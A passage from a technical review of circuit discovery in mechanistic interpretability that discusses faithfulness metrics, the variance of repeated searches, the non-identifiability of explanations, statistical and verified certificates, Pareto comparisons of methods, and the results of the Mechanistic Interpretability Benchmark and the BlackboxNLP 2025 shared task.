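Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the ablation. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the nodes inside it, so a circuit can score well because it still works with the replaced values. To test this, they took 100 reversals that occurred on both sets of prompts and restored the network's normal values on some of the edges outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of edges that, when restored, gave the better circuit the better faithfulness score, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges was enough.

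This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets of edges for each pair, and some may have worked by luck. It would help to know how often the same procedure reverses a ranking that was already correct. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match all the network's answers without containing its mechanism, so the score for answers doesn't directly test the mechanism either.

Researchers should treat small differences in faithfulness as ties, and report both how often a circuit gives the same answer as the network and how closely its probabilities match the network's.

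### Why repeated searches return different circuits

If faithfulness can't reliably separate similar circuits, repeated searches will probably return different ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies three kinds of variation.

The first kind appears when the search uses a new sample of prompts from the same source. They trace part of it to how EAP-IG averages gradients, which gives every step between the two inputs equal weight, even if the activation changes much more in one step than in another. Their variant, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in that step:

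$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ is the slope there. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step, when each unit of activation adds 1 to the output, and by 1 in the second step, when it adds nothing. The output rises by 3, which matches CEAP's result. EAP-IG gives 2 because it multiplies the total rise in activation, 4, by the average slope, 0.5.

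CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, and each method's circuits were compared across samples by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful.

The second kind of variation comes from rewording the prompts, and better scoring doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group but almost no shared edges across groups. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a whole task may not exist, because nobody can list every wording. But that conclusion relies on comparing edges, and different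 edges can carry out the same computation.

The third kind is variation in faithfulness between individual prompts, which they consider mostly harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes extreme when the network's own behaviour is weak. If the output measure should change by 5.0 and the circuit changes it by 5.2, faithfulness is 1.04. If it should change by 0.1 and the circuit changes it by 0.3, faithfulness is 3, although the error is 0.2 in both cases.

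### Do the differences matter?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. In its copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and should then predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words are in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

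The circuits differed a lot, and most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than changing the words. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average overlap between two runs on the same band was 0.385, compared with 0.366 for runs on different bands. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.385 means that about 56% of each circuit's edges are also in the other.

Most of these differences had little to do with word frequency. The researchers took the edges that ACDC found for only one band and added them to the edges common to all the circuits. In every model, the added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by an average of at least 81% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers call the apparent specialization "phantom specialization".

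They also trained small transformers to use two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their tests did detect this difference, so they can find real specialization.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges.

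In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis rather than the words, with less reassuring results. The analyses combined different search objectives, ablations, replacement inputs, faithfulness measures, size thresholds, prompt formats and random samples. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 7,561 returned a circuit. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%. In a functional comparison, they agreed about 60% of the time, barely more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

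A person describing these circuits would also reach contradictory conclusions. The most common description, which fit 41% of the circuits, was a widely distributed mechanism mainly in the early layers. The second most common, which fit 28%, was a small mechanism mainly in the late layers.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. About a third had 10 edges, while the largest had 10,000, and two circuits of those sizes can't have an overlap above 0.001. One of the four measures also accepted almost every circuit and supplied just over half of the total. Among circuits of equal size, Mahale found that descriptions differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The searches therefore find something real about the network, but two competent researchers could still disagree about where the mechanism is.

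The two studies are compatible. One search method with fixed settings can return different edges for the same computation, while different methods and settings can return circuits that behave differently. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from an overlap score, so they should run each circuit on the other's inputs. Repeating a search and keeping the edges that most runs select also helps, and it raised accuracy by about five points in the copying experiments.

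### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Even an exhaustive search might find more than one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR for two inputs. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately. The researchers looked for circuits that give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them with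 an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

| What passed | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Consistent readings of each circuit, on average | About 536 |
| Combinations of a circuit and a reading | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test couldn't determine which one the network uses.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

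These tests are fairly easy to pass because XOR has only four possible inputs, and a task with more varied inputs would exclude more explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations that passed, at least up to four gates. But larger networks contain many more candidate explanations, so it isn't clear whether more or fewer would pass in a larger network trained on a more varied task.

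Yavuz provides some evidence from pretrained models, using questions that need two steps. To name the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is "France" can make the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". This kind of patch made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one for 28 of 32 questions, in three models with one to two billion parameters.

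Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change. This was less common when the model was confident, happening for 4 of the 13 questions where the right answer led by at least four logits. Yavuz chose that cutoff after looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. Being able to change an answer is also a much weaker requirement than being a faithful circuit.

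The most practical reply to the identifiability problem is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits each let a researcher predict and control the network, either will do. This reply is enough for editing the network, but not for finding out which algorithm it uses.

Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that this did not single out one explanation in its experiments. It also seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more node. For example, in Hadad and colleagues' toy network, 16 of the 64 subsets of the six nodes give the right output on every input, by direct count. The smallest subset reads $x_2$ directly, but the full network also contains a different algorithm, in which $v_2$ and $v_4$ recover $x_2$ by cancelling $x_1$.

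A stricter definition of a valid explanation would exclude more candidates. It could require the explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Combining several kinds of test would also rule out more candidates, though nobody has shown that this leaves only one explanation.

### When two explanations are equivalent

Some of the competing explanations may also be the same explanation in different forms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This leads to a test of whether two networks work in the same way, which doesn't require anyone to describe how they work:

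1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Compare the internal activations of a network with those of one of its own variants and with those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Count how often the network's own variant is the closer match.

If the networks work the same way, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0.5 if the variant is closer three quarters of the time and 0 if it is always closer.

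The researchers first tried this on transformers whose algorithms were known. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with each other. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The score therefore reflects how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are exactly equivalent.

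They then applied the test to indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could explain a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

However, the researchers made the language model variants by changing components outside the circuits others had already found, so the test assumes that those circuits are right. It also compares networks, whereas in the harder case of non-identifiability, two different algorithms both fit a single network.

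### Statistical certificates

Two recent methods give stronger guarantees than an average score on a test set. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of interventions. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of tests needed to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$, with an error probability of at most $\delta$:

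$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An estimate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that contain the true average at every point in the experiment, with 95% probability overall. This makes the ranges wider. After 2,000 tests, the simple version gives a margin of 0.070 instead of 0.030. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary gives a margin of about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 small.

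In that experiment, Asiaee restored a circuit's normal activations in a run on an altered prompt and measured how much of the right name's lead returned. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the lead on average. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 102 tests, and certifying at least 95% took 357, which is few enough for routine use.

But a circuit of only three name-mover heads recovered 96.4%, and 110 tests certified that it recovers at least 90%. These heads depend on earlier ones to detect the repeated name. Copying their normal activations also copies the earlier heads' results, so the certified score doesn't mean that the three heads can do the task alone.

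The certificate also applies only to the interventions the researcher chose. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. One version matched the original 99.0% of the time when the test swapped a tenth of that version's remaining units, but only 68.9% of the time when the test swapped half. Both estimates can be sound, but they support very different claims. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one also needs to correct for the number tested.

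### Provable circuits

Statistical certificates describe an average, so a circuit can have one and still fail on particular inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays close to the network on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. They feed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and use verifier software to bound the largest possible difference between the outputs. A second kind of proof covers the ablation, showing that the circuit stays close to the network whatever activations the parts outside it take, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce them.

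For the first kind of proof, the table compares circuits from an ordinary greedy search with circuits from a search that checks every removal with the verifier. "Robust" is the share of ordinary circuits that stayed within the permitted difference over the whole region. For the verified circuits, this share was 100% by construction.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, ordinary and verified | Time, ordinary and verified |
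|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, so the main drawback of verification is the time it takes. In some runs, Hadad and colleagues also showed that a circuit was the smallest possible. They looked for small sets of nodes where every working circuit must include at least one node from each set, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size.

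All these networks are small image classifiers, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. It is also less clear what such a proof would mean for text, because slightly changing the vector for a word usually gives something that no sentence would produce, while an image with slightly changed pixels is still a possible image. A proof that a circuit's outputs match the network's also doesn't show what the circuit's nodes represent, and the same could be proved of other circuits.

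## Judging whether a method improves both interpretability and efficiency

A graph can pass all the tests in the previous section and still require too much computation to build or be too hard to read. Comparing methods therefore needs criteria besides faithfulness.

### What counts as an improvement

Suppose each method gets a score $c_i$ on several criteria, where higher is better. Method A dominates method B if

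$$c_i(A) \ge c_i(B) \text{ for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad c_j(A) > c_j(B) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

Switching from B to A is then a Pareto improvement. Mueller calls for such improvements, judged by interpretability to people, computation and labour. The numbers in the table below are invented, and all the graphs are equally faithful. "Predictions" is the share of new interventions whose results people predict correctly from the graph.

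| Method | Predictions | GPU-hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70% | 10 | 20 |
| A | 70% | 1 | 20 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 15 |
| C | 60% | 1 | 15 |

Method A is a Pareto improvement on the old method because it saves computation and loses nothing, but its graphs are no easier to understand. Method B is a joint improvement because its graphs are easier to understand and it uses less computation. Method C saves as much computation as B, but it is not a Pareto improvement because people understand its graphs less well than the old method's. Mueller's call covers both A and B, so a method can satisfy it without making any graph easier to understand.

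Researchers also use the term for other criteria. Arora and colleagues write that RelP, their attribution method for neurons, "Pareto-dominates" two other ways of scoring edges. They mean that its circuits are more faithful and complete for a given number of edges. This comparison doesn't test whether people can understand the circuits.

Real measurements are rarely as clear as the invented ones. Chang and colleagues timed several ways of locating the variables behind multiple-choice answers in Gemma-2-2B. Three learn a mask that selects which neurons, principal components or autoencoder features to swap. The others use PLOT, distributed alignment search (DAS), or both.

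| Method | Average interchange intervention accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | 0.725 | 13.6 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 0.756 | 15.0 |
| Mask over principal components | 0.857 | 15.1 |
| PLOT, then DAS | 0.875 | 25.3 |
| PLOT alone | 0.861 | 67.5 |
| Full DAS | 0.896 | 509.6 |

PLOT followed by DAS dominates PLOT alone, since it is both faster and more accurate. Going by the measured times, no other method in the table dominates another. But the mask over autoencoder features is only about ten seconds faster than the mask over principal components, and both times varied by more than that between runs. If we count this as a tie, the mask over principal components dominates because it is more accurate. The choice among the four remaining methods depends on how much extra time a small gain in accuracy justifies.

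### Why faithfulness comes first

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues treat faithfulness as one of several criteria to balance, along with sparsity, generality and selectivity. It works better here as a requirement that a method must meet before we compare its interpretability and efficiency. Otherwise the best method would be to draw a single node labeled "grammar", which is easy to understand and needs no computation, even if it didn't reflect how the network works.

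Raising the threshold for including a node makes almost any graph smaller, quicker to label and easier to read, but usually less faithful. The agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues fully annotated had 86 nodes and a clear explanation for each step, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. A rival method that produced a graph with 300 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.8 would look worse on readability and labour, although it would explain far more of the behaviour.

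A researcher can avoid this by choosing a level in advance, such as 0.8 on held-out data, finding the smallest graph from each method that reaches it, and comparing only those graphs for readability and efficiency. Repeating the comparison at a second level is useful because the method with the smallest graph at 0.8 may need the largest one at 0.95.

### What a fair comparison fixes and measures

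Both methods need to explain the same behaviour of the same model, using the same replacement activations and held-out inputs. They also need the same total compute budget, which includes training helper modules, trying out settings and failed runs. If a method requires a lot of one-time computation, the researcher has to say how many studies share it.

The measurements should then cover faithfulness, the size of the graph, computing time, hours of human work and how well people understand the result. Understanding is the hardest to measure. One direct approach is to have people predict interventions:

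1. Give each participant a finished graph and a new input.
2. Describe an intervention, such as replacing the activation of the node labelled "number" with its value from a plural sentence.
3. Ask what the network will output.
4. Run the intervention and compare.

Some participants should get the same graph with its labels shuffled, and others should get only examples of the network's inputs and outputs. These controls matter because participants can score well above chance without using or understanding the explanation, as Chen and Colin and colleagues found with feature labels. Timing the participants also gives an estimate of how much work it takes to read the graph.

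Such a study doesn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 290 independent predictions for each method. Predictions from the same person are not fully independent, so the required number would be somewhat higher.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The main comparison available so far is a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. It fixes the models, tasks, input pairs and test data, so results from different methods are comparable. Four tasks appear in both of its tracks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The first two are standard in the field. The researchers chose the other two because hardly anyone had studied them, so existing methods are less likely to have been tuned to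 them.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so it has no successful behaviour to explain on that task. The researchers trained a fifth, smaller model to implement a particular circuit, so they knew which circuit was correct.

Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the final scores come from a private test set. For indirect object identification, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

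### Two scores for a family of circuits

The circuit track scores a method rather than a single circuit. For each model and task, the method supplies circuits of up to 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges, and the full network completes the series. With $f(C_k)$ as the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

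The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit is from matching the network, including any parts of the network that work against the right answer, so a perfect score is 0.

CPR and CMD suit different purposes. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2, the five-step version of edge attribution has a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits favour the right name about three times as strongly as the network does. Such circuits help someone looking for the parts that support the answer, but they misrepresent the network. The same method also has an excellent CMD of 0.04 on this task. The two scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with a CPR of 3.20 have a CMD of at least 2.20.

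Both scores combine faithfulness and size, so they come close to comparing circuits at a fixed level of faithfulness. But they give little weight to circuits small enough for a person to read. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, and nine tenths lies above 10%, which is about 3,200 edges in a GPT-2 small graph with 32,491 edges.

A method whose circuits recover nothing with 2% of the edges (about 650) and everything with 5% (about 1,600) would have a CMD of 0.034, close to the scores of the best methods on this model. A method can therefore have a low CMD without producing a useful graph small enough to read. The faithfulness of the smallest circuits is a better guide for someone who wants a readable graph.

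### Attribution against exact patching

The table gives CMD for a selection of methods. The last column comes from the model with a known circuit. It shows the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, colour questions | Known circuit |
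|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Plain attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Five steps, blending the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Five steps, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Attribution is nearly as good as exact patching in GPT-2 small and much better in Qwen. On CPR, exact patching is more clearly ahead in GPT-2 small, scoring 2.30 against 1.85 for the five-step method that blends inputs. In Qwen, exact patching does worse on both tasks.

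Exact patching probably did badly in Qwen partly because the computation it needs limited the researchers to fewer examples. That makes the comparison unfair if the aim is to find the best circuit from the same examples, but not if the aim is to find the best circuit with the same computation. The result for the known circuit is harder to explain, because too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. A systematic problem seems likely, such as scoring edges one at a time.

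More steps don't always improve attribution. For Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions, plain attribution has a CMD of 0.18 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the five-step methods.

Two features of the benchmark also affect the ranking. Circuits found with patches from the alternative input did better than those found with average activations (0.03 against 0.29 for plain attribution in GPT-2 small). Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation uses the same kind of patch. The benchmark also counts including a node as including all its outgoing edges, so methods that select whole nodes can't produce circuits as small as those found by methods that select edges.

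### Locating named variables

In the second track, each method gets a high-level causal model and has to find the part of the activations that plays the role of a given variable. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, except on indirect object identification. This track includes a fifth task about the continent, country and language of cities. Half of its test prompts ask about the attribute being swapped, and half ask about something else. Swapping "country" should change the answer to a question about the country but not the answer to one about the continent, so the task tests selectivity to some extent.

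DAS uses the causal model to learn directions. The other methods start with the entries of the activation vector, its principal components or features from published sparse autoencoders, and use the causal model only to learn which of them to swap. The table gives average accuracy across layers, in percent, with the best layer in parentheses.

| What the method swaps | Position of right option, colour questions, Gemma-2 | Position of right option, easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | Country of a city, Llama-3.1 | Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 |
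|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS scores highest in every column, and autoencoder features score lower than neurons. The exceptions elsewhere in the results are small. For example, for the continent of a city in Gemma-2, the best layer scores 72 with features and 71 with neurons.

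This result is serious for dictionaries, since finding a concept should be one of their strengths, but it has limits. The "neurons" here are mostly entries of the residual stream, unlike the neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits. The variables were known in advance, so the track didn't test the main attraction of a dictionary, which is that it may suggest variables nobody had thought of. It also didn't require anyone to interpret the selected features or neurons.

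Chang and colleagues' later results on the colour questions are more mixed. Features did better than neurons for the letter of the right answer (0.80 against 0.66) but worse for its position (0.71 against 0.79).

### The 2025 shared task

Mueller and colleagues left the benchmark open to new methods, and the BlackboxNLP workshop used it for a public competition. Four teams entered ten methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

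One team averaged the edge scores from three attribution methods and a learned edge mask. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, above the 2.30 of exact patching. But the researcher has to run all four methods, so this trades more computation for a higher score.

Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. They resampled the training data many times and removed edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimization program. The circuits matched the best earlier CMD scores on several tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 their CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution.

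A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the same task, this worked well in GPT-2 small (CMD of 0.02) but not in Qwen-2.5 (CMD of 0.57).

The variable track had only one team, which added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. Average accuracy rose from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a city's country in Llama-3.1. The simpler of the team's two methods scored 53% for the carry variable, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated.

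For its 2026 edition, BlackboxNLP added a track on the reproducibility and reliability of interpretability analyses, with a challenge to reproduce earlier work. The track is useful because circuits vary so much between searches, but it doesn't assess whether a method is more efficient or easier to understand.

### What the scores leave out

Neither track measures whether people can understand the result. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues say the benchmark covers only faithfulness and sparsity because these are the most practical to measure on a large scale. They suggest combining the two tracks to compare complete causal graphs made of learned directions or subspaces. Such graphs would be a good starting point for the prediction test described above, which needs both edges and labelled nodes.

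The benchmark doesn't score running time either, and Arad and colleagues say that methods with similar scores could have very different running times. Missing results in the table don't reliably indicate that a method is slow, since a team may have left out a model because of a deadline or a lack of memory.

A method can therefore lead both tracks without anyone knowing whether it improves interpretability or efficiency. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose a common evaluation framework with five dimensions, but they list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

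### The candidates

None of the six candidates below has shown a gain in both interpretability and efficiency.

| Comparison | What improved | What got worse or nobody measured | Missing evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution against exact patching | Computation | Readability not measured, but the kinds of node are the same | Exact patching with equally many examples on larger models | Pareto improvement in computation |
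| Feature dictionaries against neurons | Readability, according to people's ratings | Computation got worse; labour not measured | Hours saved per study; ratings against MLP neurons | Trade-off |
| Neuron circuits with RelP against dictionaries | Computation | Readability not compared | People's predictions from equally faithful circuits | Possible Pareto improvement |
| PLOT with DAS against full DAS | Computation | Accuracy slightly lower on the largest task; labour not measured | More runs, models and tasks | Probable Pareto improvement in computation |
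| Weight-sparse training against ordinary training | Readability | Capability got worse; a new model has to be trained | A way to explain models already in use | Trade-off |
| Hypotheses from language models against hypotheses from people | Possibly labour | Accuracy, computation and checking time not compared | A complete trial on new input pairs | Too early to judge |

Attribution has the strongest case, since exact patching took about 8,000 times as much computation in the budget worked out earlier for GPT-2 small. The loss in CMD is only 0.01, and a researcher who wants more accuracy can still patch the highest-scoring edges exactly. But attribution produces the same kind of graph, so finding out what each head does takes as long as before.

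For feature dictionaries, the comparison depends on whether a researcher has to train the dictionary or can download one. Even with a downloaded dictionary, the gain in readability is uncertain, because human ratings compared features with entries of MLP outputs, not with MLP neurons. Nobody has shown how many hours of interpretation a dictionary saves.

Circuits built from neurons scored with RelP don't require anyone to train a dictionary, and they match dictionary circuits in size and faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. The neurons still need labels, however. Arora and colleagues used descriptions from an earlier project by a team that included two of them. For each neuron, that team generated 20 candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Llama-3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each needs separate labels for positive and negative activations,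 for a total of about 917,000 labels. The dictionaries for its MLP outputs need only slightly more, since they have about 1.05 million features.

RelP's advantage over other attribution methods is also less general than Arora and colleagues suggest. In Llama-3.1 it only ties with plain attribution on average, although they describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark. It does better on the harder science questions (0.15 against 0.18, where lower is better) and worse on the easier ones (0.15 against 0.11). The stronger evidence for RelP comes from circuits of single neurons, which the benchmark's circuit results don't cover.

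The case for PLOT depends on whether it is as accurate as full DAS. The two tied on four-bit addition, but on the colour questions PLOT with DAS averaged about two points less. With five runs of each method, that difference is about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it could easily be chance, but it could also be a real loss of two points or more. Both methods use the same causal model, so their node names are equally readable, and with either method someone still has to write the model and the input pairs.

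The test suits weight-sparse training less well because the two methods being compared explain different models. Someone deciding which model to train would also need to compare the models' capabilities. Mueller and colleagues expect that aligning readable features with neurons would require many more parameters or some loss of performance.

Using language models to generate hypotheses is still mostly a proposal. Mueller and colleagues suggest that an agent could propose a causal model, test it with DAS or a learned mask, and revise it repeatedly. They cite earlier studies in which language models generated hypotheses or helped people interpret neurons, but neither task is the same as finding the algorithm behind a behaviour. If this worked, it would combine readable variables with less human labour, which none of the other candidates offers for an existing model. It would probably use more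 computation, because each proposed causal model needs its own search, and people would still have to check whether the agent's names fit the variables it found.
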